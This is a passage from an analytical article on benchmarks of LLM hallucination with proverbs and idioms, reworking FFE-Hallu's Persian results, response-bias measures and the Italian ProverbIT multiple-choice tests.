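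Hosseini and colleagues use "overgeneration" for models that hallucinate heavily, which is closer to the linguists' sense. In linguistics, a grammar overgenerates when it produces ungrammatical sentences. Here, a model overgenerates when it produces sayings that don't exist in Persian. SHROOM's test would often give a different result. An invented proverb that expressed the definition well would pass, while the real expression "to break a vow", offered for the meaning of resolving not to repeat a mistake, would fail because the definition doesn't imply it.

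### Producing a saying from its meaning

For the production task, Hosseini and colleagues collected 200 Persian idioms and proverbs and took their definitions from Abadis, an online dictionary. They gave the models each definition in two wordings, the dictionary's own and a paraphrase by GPT-4o. People checked that the paraphrases added no information. The paraphrases were a precaution against memorisation, since a model trained on the dictionary entry might simply complete it. The prompt included two worked examples, one idiom and one proverb.

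Hosseini and colleagues had native speakers label every answer, with these results, in percent:

| Model | Correct: dictionary | Correct: paraphrase | Incorrect: dictionary | Incorrect: paraphrase | Hallucinated: dictionary | Hallucinated: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.5 | 59.5 | 19 | 23.5 | 20.5 | 17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 53 | 35 | 33 | 15 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5 | 47 | 24.5 | 27.5 | 27 | 25 |
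| Gemma3-27B | 22.5 | 30.5 | 38 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.5 | 18 | 40.5 | 24.5 | 42 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7 | 10 | 23.5 | 21 | 69.5 | 69 |

Even the lowest rate here, 14%, is well above the rate in GPT-4o's Slovene lists, where unsupported expressions filled 5% of the places. The tasks differ in difficulty as well as language. GPT-4o could list any famous proverbs, whereas these models had to give a saying for one particular meaning.

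### Wrong sayings and invented ones

Two further measures help to explain the differences between models. The first is the share of answers that are real sayings, whether or not they fit, which is the correct and incorrect answers added together. The second is the share of a model's errors that are hallucinated:

hallucinated share of errors = hallucinated / (incorrect + hallucinated)

For the dictionary wordings, they come out as follows:

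| Model | Real sayings | Hallucinated share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 52% |
| Gemma3-27B | 60.5% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58% | 51% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.5% | 75% |

Four of the six models invented about half of their wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3 hallucinated twice as often as GPT-4.1, but it was also wrong twice as often, so its wrong answers were no more likely to be invented. The other two models were Claude, whose wrong answers were usually real sayings with a different meaning, and Qwen, whose wrong answers usually weren't Persian sayings.

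Claude hallucinated less than GPT-4.1 but was also right less often. Out of 200 answers each, Claude gave 100 correct sayings, 70 real ones with the wrong meaning and 30 hallucinated ones, while GPT-4.1 gave 121, 38 and 41. Hosseini and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 had the lowest hallucination rates on every task, but their figures for this task show Claude lowest with both wordings.

The better model depends on how much worse an invented saying is than a misused one. Claude invented 11 fewer sayings than GPT-4.1 but gave 32 more real ones that didn't fit, so it is preferable only if an invention is at least about three times as harmful as a misuse. The ratio is nearly the same with the paraphrased definitions. People who look up every suggestion might still prefer Claude, because misused proverbs are easier to catch, but GPT-4.1 would probably be better for someone who copies the answer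 straight into a speech.

With only 200 meanings, some of these gaps could be due to chance. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate *p* measured on *n* items is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A rate of 20% on 200 items has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way. The margin on a difference between two models is larger because both rates are uncertain. Claude's hallucination rate is 5.5 points below GPT-4.1's, but the margin on that difference is about 7.5 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, so it isn't clear which model hallucinates less. GPT-4.1's 10.5-point lead in correct answers is slightly larger than its margin of 9.7 points.

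The hallucinated share of errors is 22 points higher for GPT-4.1 than for Claude, with a margin of error of about 14 points. This is the clearest difference between the two, but it shrinks to 12 points with the paraphrased definitions, which is within the margin, so confirming it would take a larger test. Sampling error could not plausibly explain the larger differences, such as the one between Qwen's 69.5% and Claude's 15%.

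### Does paraphrasing reduce hallucination?

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that paraphrased definitions generally reduced hallucination, and suggest that the new wording helped models access what they knew about idioms. Hallucination fell in five of the six models, by 0.5 points for Qwen, 1 for Claude, 2 for DeepSeek-R1, 3.5 for GPT-4.1 and 5.5 for Gemma. It rose by 5.5 points for DeepSeek-V3.

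This is weak evidence for a general effect. If paraphrasing made no difference and each model's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five of the six would fall about 11% of the time. The models also all answered the same 200 items, so a few definitions that GPT-4o happened to make clearer could have lowered several rates at once.

Each change is also small compared with the margin of error, but that margin is too wide if it treats the two wordings as separate samples, because both express the same 200 meanings. A paired test would be more sensitive because it looks only at the meanings where a model's label changed. GPT-4.1 went from 41 hallucinated answers to 34. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if seven meanings improved and none got worse, but could easily explain the drop if 27 improved and 20 got worse. The published totals are consistent with either.

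A further problem with DeepSeek-V3's result is that its three figures for paraphrased definitions in the January 2026 preprint add up to only 90%, which leaves 20 answers unaccounted for. (DeepSeek-R1's add up to 99.5%, one answer short.) A single wrong digit would explain the larger gap. If the incorrect share were 34.5% instead of 24.5%, for example, the row would total 100% and the hallucination rate would not change. In April 2026 the publisher's page for the paper by Hosseini and colleagues listed no erratum, although the published table could have been corrected without one.

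The missing answers matter for the claim about paraphrasing. In the printed figures, the hallucination rate falls by an average of 1.2 points across the six models. If all 20 missing answers were hallucinated, DeepSeek-V3's rate would be 57.5% and the six-model average would instead rise by 0.5 points.

The comparison is more useful for its original purpose, checking whether the models had memorised dictionary entries. If they had been relying on the dictionary's exact words, their scores should have fallen when those words changed. Four of the six models scored higher, Gemma by 8 points, and the other two lost 1.5 points or less. So there is no sign that memorised wording inflated the scores.

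### Translating English sayings into Persian

For the translation task, Hosseini and colleagues collected 200 English idioms and proverbs online in pairs with Persian equivalents, which native Persian speakers fluent in English then checked. The results, with the same two derived measures, are:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucinated | Real sayings | Hallucinated share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
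| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 10% | 25% | 75% | 71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 9% | 31% | 69% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 12% | 56% | 44% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.5% | 7.5% | 62% | 38% | 89% |
| Gemma3-27B | 15% | 9% | 76% | 24% | 89% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.5% | 1.5% | 94% | 6% | 98% |

Every model hallucinated more here than in production, and hallucinations made up a much larger share of the errors. Claude no longer has the lowest rate, although its 6-point gap to GPT-4.1 is again too small to be sure of. Qwen produced only 12 real Persian sayings in 200 attempts, 9 of them correct.

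The translation and production tasks differ in too many ways for their results to show that translation makes models invent more. They use different sets of sayings. The translation prompt contains no worked examples and lets the model list several candidates before making a final choice, while the production prompt allows only one expression. GPT-4.1 and Claude also got more answers right in translation than in production, so the translation task wasn't simply harder for them.

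The biggest obstacle is that the hallucinated label covers both literal translations and invented sayings. Both tasks use this label, but the model has a foreign image to copy only in translation. In the other task it works from a definition, and a definition of "kick the bucket" would mention dying but not a bucket. Hosseini and colleagues observe that GPT-4.1 and Claude often translated too literally, while the two DeepSeek models frequently merged pieces of real expressions or made up plausible ones. They don't report how many answers fell into each group.

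Results from other languages give some idea of how large the literal group can be. In *G-IdiomAlign*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models for equivalent idioms across nine languages, not including Persian. They gave the models either the idiom alone or the idiom with an English definition. Two people sorted the errors of one model, Qwen3-8B, a much smaller relative of Qwen3-235B, by type. After they discarded empty and garbled outputs, 189 remained in each condition.

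When the model had only the idiom, 136 outputs were wrong, and 60 of those (44%) were word-for-word translations that lost the meaning. When it also had the definition, 66 were wrong, and only 6 of those (9%) were word-for-word. FFE-Hallu's translation task resembles the first condition because the model gets an English saying without a definition. Its production task supplies the meaning and no foreign saying, so literal translation could well explain part of the gap between the tasks.

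These shares can't be used to correct the Persian figures, because Ye and colleagues studied one small model and their categories don't separate invented idioms from real ones with the wrong meaning. But the correction could be large. If half of Claude's hallucinated translations were literal, it would have invented a saying in 15.5% of its translations, about as often as in production. If only a tenth were literal, the figure would be 28%, nearly double its production rate.

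Qwen3-235B's 94% is ambiguous for a different reason. Hosseini and colleagues describe its translations as mostly fabricated or ungrammatical, but their definition of figurative hallucination covers expressions that sound idiomatic and plausible, which ungrammatical text does not. An ungrammatical answer is a failure to produce usable Persian, and it is unlikely to fool a native speaker, though it could mislead a learner. Separate counts for literal, ungrammatical and plausible invented answers would show how often each model made up something that a reader might take for a real proverb.

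## Yes-or-no tests of invented expressions

In FFE-Hallu's detection task, Hosseini and colleagues ask each model two questions about each of 200 invented Persian expressions. The right answer is "yes" to whether the expression is fake and "no" to whether it is real. A program reads the answers and counts the false acceptances. Each answer is labeled either correct or hallucinated, so under the published rule "I'm not sure" would count as a hallucination.

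Asking both questions shows whether a model favours one word. A model that answered "no" to everything would score perfectly when asked whether the fakes were real, but would accept all 200 when asked whether they were fake. Its cross-prompt agreement, the share of fakes on which it gives the same verdict both times, would be zero.

### False acceptance under each question

The results, as percentages of the 200 fakes, are:

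| Model | Accepted when asked "Is this fake?" | Accepted when asked "Is this real?" | Average | Cross-prompt agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5 | 7.5 | 14.5 | 86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37 | 4.5 | 20.75 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5 | 2.5 | 21 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 3.5 | 33.25 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.5 | 45 | 61.75 | 63.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 94.5 | 72 | 83.25 | 75.5 |

Every model accepted more fakes when asked "Is this fake?" than when asked "Is this real?". The difference is largest for DeepSeek-V3, which accepted 126 fakes with the first question and 7 with the second. It would rank fourth of the six models on the first question alone and second on the second alone. GPT-4.1 has the best average because the wording affected it least, although three other models accepted fewer fakes than it did when asked "Is this real?".

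Agreement has to be read alongside the error rates. Gemma has the second-highest agreement, but Hosseini and colleagues point out that this is because it consistently mistook fake sayings for real ones.

Models also handled some kinds of fake better than others. Who wrote the fakes doesn't explain the difference, because native speakers made one of the two easier kinds (word perturbation) and GPT-4o drafted the other (cultural fabrication). Inverted proverbs may be harder because they can keep every word of the original. These comparisons are less certain than the overall rates because they use fewer items. If the four kinds are equally common, each has 50 fakes, and a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

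### Fakes accepted under both questions

A model that says an invented expression is real, and also says it isn't fake, has endorsed it more clearly than a model that gives only one of those answers. Hosseini and colleagues don't report how often models gave both answers, but their figures are enough to work it out.

Let *F* be the share of fakes accepted when the question is "Is this fake?", *R* the share accepted when it is "Is this real?", and *B* the share accepted under both. The verdicts disagree on the fakes that the model accepted under only one question, so the disagreement *D* is (*F* − *B*) + (*R* − *B*). Rearranging gives:

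*B* = (*F* + *R* − *D*) / 2

For GPT-4.1, agreement of 86% means disagreement of 14%, so *B* is (21.5 + 7.5 − 14) / 2, or 7.5%. The same figures show how often each model rejected a fake both times and how often it contradicted itself:

| Model | Accepted under both | Rejected under both | Contradictory verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5% | 59.5% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.5% | 36% | 61.5% |
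| Qwen3-235B | 3.5% | 62% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.5% | 78.5% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.5% | 20% | 36.5% |
| Gemma3-27B | 71% | 4.5% | 24.5% |

GPT-4.1 has the lowest average but comes fourth here. It accepted 15 invented expressions both times, compared with 7 for Qwen and 3 for DeepSeek-R1. The gap with Qwen is small enough to be due to chance, but the gap with DeepSeek-R1 probably isn't.

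A low figure in the first column doesn't mean that a model recognises fakes. DeepSeek-V3 accepted only 5 fakes under both questions, but it gave contradictory answers on 123. GPT-4.1 is still the best of the six at giving the right verdict however the question is worded, as it rejected 157 fakes both times.

The few fakes that DeepSeek-V3 accepted both times could also be a coincidence. It accepted 63% of all fakes when asked "Is this fake?", so if its two answers were unrelated, it would still have accepted 4 or 5 of the 7 fakes it called real both times. The same calculation gives about 3 fakes for GPT-4.1, but it accepted 15 both times, which is every fake it called real. GPT-4.1 may have learned wrong versions of these sayings, or some may be real sayings mislabelled as fake.

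### Giving the same answer to opposite questions

If a fake counts as accepted only when a model accepts it under both of two opposite questions, most acceptances disappear for every model except Claude and Gemma. The acceptances that disappear are contradictions, in which the model answered "yes" to both questions or "no" to both. In the published results, the repeated answer was nearly always "no". DeepSeek-V3 answered "no" to both questions for 121 fakes and "yes" to both for 2.

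The direction is uncertain, though, because the paper's appendix prints the two prompts under each other's names. If the researchers' code followed the appendix, the higher rates belong to "Is this real?" and the models were answering "yes" to both questions. The main text consistently reports the opposite, so a slip in the appendix is more likely, but readers who need to rely on the direction can check the code in the project's repository. The share of fakes accepted under both questions is the same either way.

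The test has no "I don't know" option, so some of the contradictions may reflect uncertainty rather than a preference for a word. Someone who had never heard a saying might also answer "no" twice, because they couldn't confirm that it was real or that it was fake.

There is some evidence of a similar pattern in English. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether five models share people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey question puts to them. The questions, all about legal texts, first offered two options, such as "valid" or "void". When Braun instead asked in English whether a clause was valid, yes or no, the models answered "no" between 31% and 203% more often than they had answered "void", depending on the model. Braun also asked "Do you disagree?" and concluded that the models favoured the word "no" regardless of what it meant.

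The counts for "Do you disagree?" suggest that the models were rejecting the description in the question rather than favouring a particular word. Google's Gemma 2 picked the first option, such as "valid", 2,985 times out of 3,394 when it saw both options. To be consistent, it should have said "no" about as often when asked whether it disagreed with that option, but it did so only 1,605 times. All five models chose the second option more often when asked this question than when they saw both options, even though choosing it meant saying "yes".

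Either tendency would lead a model to answer "no" to both of FFE-Hallu's questions, because "no" rejects both descriptions, "real" and "fake". But Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, so the English result is only weak evidence about Persian.

### A test with no real sayings

Asking both questions reveals a model that always answers with the same word, but not one that calls every expression fake, because every expression in the detection task is fake. Such a model would have a false acceptance rate of 0% and cross-prompt agreement of 100%. It would still be useless for checking proverbs, because it would also call real ones fake, including the one about the moon and the clouds.

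The main objection to the detection task is that a model can get a low false acceptance rate either by recognizing which Persian sayings exist or by tending to reject all of them. To tell these apart, researchers also need the false rejection rate, the share of real sayings that a model treats as invented.

Hosseini and colleagues could easily have measured this by asking the same two questions about each of the 200 authentic expressions they had already collected for the production task. The added cost would have been small, since model use for all their experiments came to about $80.

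### Sensitivity and response bias

With both error rates, a researcher can measure separately how well a model distinguishes real sayings from fakes and how readily it accepts sayings in general. The usual method comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that every saying has some degree of familiarity to the model. Real sayings are more familiar on average, but the two groups overlap. The model accepts any saying whose familiarity is above a cutoff, so lowering the cutoff lets in more real sayings and more fakes.

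Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false acceptance rate)

The hit rate is the share of real sayings that the model accepts, or one minus the false rejection rate. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model that can't tell real sayings from invented ones accepts the same share of each, so its d′ is zero.

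Response bias is the model's overall tendency to accept or reject sayings. One common measure, *c*, is the average of the two *z* values with the sign reversed. It is positive when the model tends to reject sayings and negative when it tends to accept them.

Two invented models show why this matters:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real sayings accepted | 60% | 95% |
| Fakes accepted | 10% | 40% |
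| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Response bias (*c*) | 0.5 | −0.7 |

B is better than A at telling real sayings from fakes. If a developer raised B's cutoff until it accepted only 10% of fakes, as A does, B would still accept about 73% of real sayings, compared with A's 60%. But in a test that contained only fakes, A would look far better, because it accepts a quarter as many fakes as B does at its current cutoff.

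Adding real sayings and reporting the percentage of correct verdicts would not fully solve the problem, because that percentage depends on the ratio of real to fake sayings. With equal numbers of each, model A gets 75% right and model B 77.5%. With four real sayings for every fake one, A gets 66% and B 88%. *Deceptively simple*, a paper on how people detect lies, describes the same problem. Someone inclined to believe everything will seem good at spotting lies if most of the statements in the test are true.

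Sensitivity is also limited because its formula assumes that familiarity varies equally among real and fake sayings. Real sayings range from the famous to the nearly forgotten, so their familiarity may well vary more. The formula also gives both kinds of error equal weight. Someone choosing a proverb for a gravestone might prefer A, because engraving a fake would be much worse than passing over a real saying.

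FFE-Hallu's figures are compatible with very different sensitivities (d′). When asked "Is this real?", DeepSeek-V3 accepted 3.5% of the fakes and Claude accepted 45%. If Claude accepted 99% of real sayings, its d′ would be about 2.5. DeepSeek-V3 would then be clearly better than Claude at telling real sayings from fakes if it accepted 95% of the real ones (a d′ of 3.5), but clearly worse if it accepted only 30% (a d′ of 1.3).

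### Tests that mix real and fake items

Psychologists have faced this problem in studying over-claiming, the tendency to claim knowledge of things that don't exist. In a 1972 consumer survey, Phillips and Clancy asked people how familiar they were with a list of nonexistent items. Like FFE-Hallu's detection task, the survey could not show whether people who claimed to know the fakes also knew more real things.

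The questionnaire in *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) has 150 items in ten categories, such as books and the physical sciences, and a fifth of the items in each category are fake. Respondents rate their familiarity with each item from 0 to 6. Keller, Bieleke and colleagues (2021), in *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits*, give "photons" as an example of a real item and "plates of parallax" as a fake one. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues argued that scoring only the fakes wastes information. They also noted that people who claim to know more of the fakes often claim to know more of the real items, so the raw false acceptance rate can mix over-claiming with knowledge.

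Paulhus and colleagues calculate accuracy (d′) and bias (a version of *c*) separately. In a preliminary study of 44 students, accuracy correlated with IQ test scores (0.48), while bias correlated with how much the students thought they knew (0.40). The two therefore seemed to measure different things.

Researchers disagree about what the bias score measures. *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?* (2016) found in a large community sample that the score was unrelated to most other measures of self-flattery but consistently related to careless answering. For a language model, a bias score would similarly show that the model leans towards accepting sayings, but not whether the cause is its training, the wording of the prompt or something else.

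*Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT got a perfect score on its first two attempts at the over-claiming questionnaire, after which the researchers dropped the measure. The fake items may have been too easy, or they may have been in GPT's training data, since psychologists have been publishing examples for years.

Vocabulary tests are a closer match for FFE-Hallu because the test-taker has to judge whether a word exists. In 1987, Meara and Buxton gave people a list of letter strings and asked which ones they knew. Some, such as "plound", looked like English words but weren't, and anyone who ticked the whole list scored zero. Martínez, Conde and colleagues gave seven models two later tests of this kind, one in English and one in Spanish, in *Establishing Vocabulary Tests as a Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023). They thought the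 format would suit language models because it penalises accepting words that don't exist.

The English test, LexTALE, has 40 real words and 20 invented ones. *Assessing partial errors via analog gaming keyboards in response conflict tasks* describes the score as the average of the percentage of real words accepted and the percentage of invented words rejected. Someone who accepted everything or rejected everything would therefore score 50. The instructions also tell people to answer "no" when they are unsure, which gives everyone roughly the same cutoff for answering "yes". FFE-Hallu's prompts tell the model to be "a careful verifier" but don't say what to do when in doubt, and a "no" to one of its two questions leads to the opposite verdict from a "no" to the other.

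An earlier idiom test, IdioTS, also included controls. *A Hard Nut to Crack* (De Luca Fornaciari, Altuna and colleagues, 2024) introduced this set of difficult English sentences, written by language experts, and tested whether models could detect any idiom in each. According to the dataset's page, De Luca Fornaciari and Melero's *Idiomatic language Test Suite (IdioTS dataset)*, 164 of the 250 sentences are idiomatic and the other 86 are distractors without idioms. The distractors expose a model that reports an idiom in every sentence, although such a model would still be right about whether one is present 66% of the time.

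IdioTS tests whether a model can tell if a sentence contains an idiom, not whether it can tell if an expression exists, so a model could do well on it and still accept an invented proverb. A Persian test that combined the two designs would include both real and invented sayings, and its score would give no advantage to a model that always accepted or always rejected them.

### Rejecting fakes but producing them

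Qwen3-235B was among the better models at detection but the worst at production. It accepted 7 of the 200 fakes under both questions, and only GPT-4.1 had a lower average. But it hallucinated 94% of its translations and about 69% of its answers when asked for a saying with a given meaning.

Hosseini and colleagues suggest that Qwen can identify invented expressions but lacks the cultural and lexical knowledge to retrieve real ones. Similarly, people often recognise words they couldn't have come up with themselves. This is why, according to *LexKO*, a paper on a Korean vocabulary test modelled on LexTALE, some researchers prefer to test learners' recall rather than recognition.

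*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) found such a gap in language models. The researchers gave models the definition of a word and, when a model failed to produce the word, asked it to pick the word from four options. In one set of 500 less common English words, four models reliably chose the right option in 643 of these cases and reliably failed in only 23. But the models did this by matching the definition to the options, not by recognising the word. FFE-Hallu's detection task gives no definition, and a fake expression can have a good meaning, so such matching wouldn't help Qwen reject it.

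A simpler explanation is that Qwen tends to reject Persian sayings in general. Its high hallucination rates suggest that it knows few of them. If so, it would reject both real and fake sayings, and the detection task would give it credit only for rejecting the fakes. Qwen did accept 74 fakes when asked "Is this fake?", but it also said that 67 of those weren't real, so the 74 acceptances are poor evidence that it readily accepts sayings.

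Claude has the opposite profile. It produced real sayings from dictionary definitions more often than any other model, but it accepted 43.5% of the fakes under both questions. A low cutoff would explain this, since Claude may know many Persian sayings and also accept anything that resembles them. DeepSeek-V3 produced fewer real sayings than Claude but also accepted far fewer fakes.

Asking Qwen about real Persian sayings would test the two explanations. If it accepted most of them while still rejecting the fakes, Hosseini and colleagues would be right that it can recognise genuine expressions. If it rejected most of them, its good detection score would mainly reflect a tendency to call sayings fake.

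Researchers could also ask Qwen whether the sayings it made up are real. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used a similar method with 1,929 trivia questions. A model judged its own earlier answer and three wrong answers written by GPT-4o, without being told which was its own, and the researchers calculated d′ and response bias for each type of answer. If Qwen rejected its invented translations much more often than real sayings, a developer could have it check each saying before showing it to the user. If it rejected both equally often, the check would discard its few correct answers at the same rate as its inventions.

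## Multiple-choice tests with no right ending

Researchers can also test for false acceptance by starting a real proverb and offering a model only false endings. *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (Mensa, Zane and colleagues, 2025) does this with 100 common Italian proverbs. Each question in its benchmark, ProverbIT, gives the beginning of a proverb, four invented endings and a fifth option, "None of the other answers", which is always correct.

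They illustrate the endings with an English proverb, "Actions speak louder than words", cut off after "speak":

| Option | Kind of ending | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Similar sound, often nonsense | prouder than swords |
| B | Literal synonym | at higher volume compared to speech |
| C | Inverse | quieter than words |
| D | Trivial | when they do |
| E | Correct answer | None of the other answers |

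The prompt tells the model to complete the proverb exactly and reply with a letter. It also says that the options contain no typing errors. Mensa and colleagues added this because models often answered as if the user had made a mistake.

### Two control tasks

A model might choose "quieter than words" because it has never learned the proverb. To check for this, Mensa and colleagues ran two more tasks with the same 100 proverbs. In free completion, the model gets only the beginning and writes the ending, and a program checks how closely that ending matches the real one. The other task repeats the multiple-choice question with the true ending added to the options.

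A model that doesn't know a proverb should usually fail both controls, writing the ending and picking it out of a list. If a model passes both but chooses an invented ending when the real one is missing, the cause is something other than ignorance of the proverb. The second control also detects a model that always answers "none", because the real ending is in the list.

Mensa and colleagues asked every question three times and took the majority answer, counting the question as wrong if there was no majority. They left the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, at 1. The scores, in percent, were:

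| Model | Only invented endings | True ending added | Free completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86 | 98 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 99 | 94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74 | 100 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 73 | 99 | 96 |
| Qwen 3 | 65 | 94 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 64 | 92 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46 | 94 | 93 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40 | 93 | 92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 28 | 71 | 68 |
| Grok 3 | 26 | 95 | 94 |
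| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 | 85 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 | 75 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 48 | 67 |

Every model did worse when the true ending was missing. The top five models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning seems to help, since Claude Sonnet 4 scored 73% with it and 46% without it.

The size of each drop gives the minimum number of proverbs that a model recognised but still got wrong. Llama 4 Maverick scored 75% with the true ending and 6% without it, so on at least 69 proverbs it picked the true ending when that was an option but failed to answer "none" when it wasn't. For o3 the minimum is 12.

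With only 100 proverbs, the gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance. o3's 12-point drop probably isn't, because both scores come from the same proverbs. Even in the least favourable case, o3 would have failed 14 proverbs only when the true ending was missing and 2 only when it was present.

Random variation in the answers doesn't explain the drop either. *ProverbIT* (Mensa, Zane and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, tested four open models once per question at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. Llama 3.1 70B completed 67 of the proverbs but answered "none" for only 14.

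### The endings that models chose

The three runs gave 300 answers per model. Grouped by type, in percent, they were:

| Model | Synonym | Other invented ending | "None" |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 | 2 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 3 | 76 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 27 | 2 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 26 | 4 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 9 | 65 |
| Qwen 3 | 21 | 17 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34 | 20 | 46 |
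| DeepSeek V3 | 30 | 32 | 38 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29 | 40 | 31 |
| Grok 3 | 54 | 19 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45 | 42 | 13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 | 32 | 64 | 4 |

The synonym was the most common wrong choice for 12 of the 13 models. The exception, Gemma 3, chose the similar-sounding ending slightly more often. When the strongest models were wrong, they almost always chose the synonym. Of DeepSeek R1's 87 wrong answers, 80 were synonyms.

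### Recalling the proverb and still choosing wrongly

DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 were the only models that provided their full reasoning, so Mensa and colleagues analysed all 600 of their answers, 16 of which had no reasoning. They counted how often each model mentioned the options and the true ending. Both models repeatedly mentioned the true ending, even in questions they got wrong. The researchers concluded that the models could recall the proverb but did not recognise that its ending was missing from the options.

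These counts are totals across many traces, so they don't show how many wrong answers followed a correct recall. The paper also prints two traces in full, and they contain quite different mistakes.

One is about the Italian counterpart of "Out of sight, out of mind", literally "Far from the eyes, far from the heart". Qwen incorrectly recalled the ending as "close to the heart", which was the inverse option, so it chose that. This is a clear false acceptance, because Qwen treated the invented version as the real proverb.

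The other is about the Italian version of "All that glitters is not gold". DeepSeek R1 recalled it word for word and identified that none of the options had the right verb. It then treated two of them as close enough in meaning to make "none" unnecessary. R1 therefore detected the missing ending here, contrary to the researchers' general conclusion.

According to R1, some sources use *brilla* ("shines"), the verb in the synonym option. If Italians do say the proverb that way, the option is a real variant. Mensa and colleagues call all the endings invented but do not describe checking whether any are in use.

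In 14 of Qwen's 113 wrong answers and 5 of R1's 87, the model concluded "none" in its reasoning but then gave a different letter. These cases, nearly a tenth of the two models' combined errors, were not acceptances of a wrong ending.

### A best guess or a false belief

A model may treat the proverb as one the user has garbled and choose "at higher volume compared to speech" because it is the option closest to what they meant, as a helpful person might. The choice doesn't necessarily show that the model accepts the wording as something English speakers say.

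The models' habit of assuming typing errors and R1's reasoning about gold both support this explanation. The new instruction rules out typing errors, but a model could still take a synonym for a loose paraphrase. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes in its title that models answer multiple-choice questions this way in general.

The synonym is still a wrong answer, because the prompt asks for an exact completion and offers "none". But the mistake may come from how the model interpreted the task rather than from an error in its knowledge of Italian. o3 chose an invented ending in 13% of its answers, but in fewer than 2% if synonyms don't count. The second figure may understate false acceptance, because o3 might have chosen some of the other invented endings if there had been no synonym.

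The weaker models' errors are harder to explain as best guesses. Llama 4 Maverick chose the inverse ending 60 times out of 300, although a synonym closer to the real meaning was always available. It also completed 88% of the proverbs without being shown any options, but picked the true ending from a list only 75% of the time. For at least 13 proverbs, then, it could write the true ending but didn't select it from the list, as a model making its best guess would have. Gemma 3 shows the same pattern, completing 67% of the proverbs but picking the true ending only 48% of the time.

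### Always option E

The correct answer in ProverbIT is always the last option, and the four endings always come in the same order. A preference for a letter can therefore look like a preference for a kind of ending. In the 2026 follow-up, the Italian model Minerva 7B chose B 62 times and never chose C, D or E. It might have favored synonyms or the letter B.

The position of the correct answer can have a large effect on accuracy in proverb questions. In *ProverbEval*, Azime, Tonja and colleagues (2024) asked models to pick the meaning of a proverb from four options. On English proverbs, Llama 3 8B got 89% right when the correct answer was always first and 24% when it was always last. GPT-4o got 99% or more either way, so the effect may be small in stronger models, at least in English. Mensa and colleagues themselves recommend randomising the answers in future work.

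Models may also avoid "none" wherever it appears among the options. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaced the correct answers to general exam questions with "None of the other answers". Some models then scored below chance, and the paper suggests that models learn in training that this option is seldom correct. ProverbIT's results fit this explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 all chose "none" less often than the 20% expected from random guessing.

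GPT-4o's accuracy fell 26 points on the English exam questions, from 84% to 58%, and 28 points on ProverbIT. The two sets of questions differ in many ways, but the similar losses suggest that much of GPT-4o's trouble with ProverbIT has little to do with proverbs. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the same substitution in 68 medical questions, and the six models they tested lost between 9 and 38 points.

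In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on questions where "none of the above" was sometimes correct. The model's score rose from 29% to 58% on questions where "none" was correct, but fell from 64% to 55% where "none" was a wrong option, and barely changed on ordinary questions. The training seems to have made the model more willing to answer "none" without teaching it much about the subjects, so a similarly trained model could do better on ProverbIT without knowing any more Italian.

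People have trouble with these questions too. Tam and colleagues cite a study in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was correct. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave 50 people three trick questions that offered only wrong answers. On average they spotted two of the three, but 14 people spotted none. Mensa and colleagues report no scores for Italian speakers, so it isn't clear how far below human performance the models are.

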